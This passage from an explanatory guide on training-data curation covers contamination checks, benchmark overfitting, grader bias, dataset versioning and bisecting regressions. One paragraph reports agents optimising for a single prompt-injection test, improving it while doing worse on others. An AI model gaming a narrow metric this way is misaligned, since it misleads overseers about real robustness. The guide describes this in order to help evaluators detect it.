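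To find paraphrases before training, Yang and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the training examples most similar to each test question, then asked a language model whether any was the same question reworded. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recent version for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, in which Claude Opus 4.6 judges pairs that pass a threshold for either word overlap or embedding similarity. This takes too much compute to run on every page of a web crawl, but it is practical for a few million fine-tuning examples.

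Rewording the test after training is a weaker check. A model that memorised the questions should do worse on new wording, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail the original question but answer a paraphrase correctly. Evaluators therefore need to count both the right answers that become wrong and the wrong answers that become right. If rewording 500 questions turns 30 right answers wrong and 28 wrong answers right, the model is probably just sensitive to wording. If it turns 60 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, contamination is a more likely explanation.

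### Misleading improvements

Even without contamination, data built to resemble a test can inflate a model's score on it. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Ten of the 1,601 methods in the study's main experiments involved training data that deliberately copied a test's format. A team should keep at least one test that the people or agents writing the data never see, with different situations and a different format, much as *Alignment Pretraining* did with its textbook questions.

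A model that both filters the data and grades the result can rate its own choices too highly. *AlpaGasus* used two related models for these tasks, which carries the same risk. If the model doesn't detect a polite kind of flattery, it will leave those answers in the dataset and then miss the same flattery in the trained assistant's replies. People can also check perhaps 200 replies from each model being compared, without knowing which model wrote them, to see whether the grader makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's. Equal error rates mostly shrink the measured difference between the models, but unequal rates can produce a difference where none exists.

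Later training may also erase a gain measured early, as it did with the documents about animal welfare. The team should therefore put both the original model and the one trained on the curated data through every remaining stage before the final test. If a full reinforcement learning run is too expensive, a shortened run on both models will at least reveal gains that disappear quickly.

### Dataset versions and change records

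A regression may appear months after a change to the data, when nobody remembers which filter ran or with what threshold. The team can trace the regression only if they can rebuild the exact dataset used to train each model. The simplest safeguard is to save every change as a new version of the dataset, identified by a hash of its files, and never edit a version in place. The training script records that hash along with its own settings.

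Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to program code, handles very large files poorly. DVC, an open-source tool, keeps the data in separate storage and puts a small text file containing the data's hash in Git. When someone checks out an old version of the code, that text file identifies the matching data, which DVC can restore. lakeFS, also open source, suits larger collections in cloud storage. It lets a team create a branch of the whole collection, try a filter on it, and merge or discard the result without copying unchanged files. Each version of a Hugging Face dataset has a commit identifier, and a training script should request that identifier instead of the latest version.

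These tools show which files changed but not why. For that, the team needs a short record with each version:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Parent version | Support exchanges, version 6 |
| Change and reason | Removed flattering answers after complaints from customers |
| Method | Filter script, judge model and its version, prompt, threshold of 0.8 |
| Effect on the data | 1,900 exchanges removed, with the number for each topic |
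| Expected result | Flattery below 15%, with no more than a 3-point loss on order questions |
| Measured result | Scores with margins, seeds, and the versions of the tests and the grader |

The version of the grader matters because a company may update a model without changing its name, and scores from before and after the update are not comparable. The team should keep removed examples in a separate file, with the reason for each removal, so that it can restore one group without undoing the other removals. The logs for *K2-Horizon* include the file and line of every document that matched a benchmark. If someone has asked the company to delete personal data, however, the record should contain only what the law allows.

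With such a history, a team can find a harmful change by repeated halving. Suppose version 4 was good, version 20 is bad, and one of the 16 changes between them is responsible. The team trains a model on version 12. If that model is bad, the harmful change is among the first eight, and otherwise it is among the last eight. Repeating the test on the remaining changes finds the harmful one in four rounds, or 12 training runs if the team uses three seeds per round. The method can identify the wrong change if two changes together cause the fault, or if the effect is smaller than the variation between runs, so the team should confirm the answer by removing that change alone from version 20.

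Restoring the old dataset doesn't repair a model already trained on the new one. The team therefore also needs to keep the last good model, so it can put that model back into service while it retrains.
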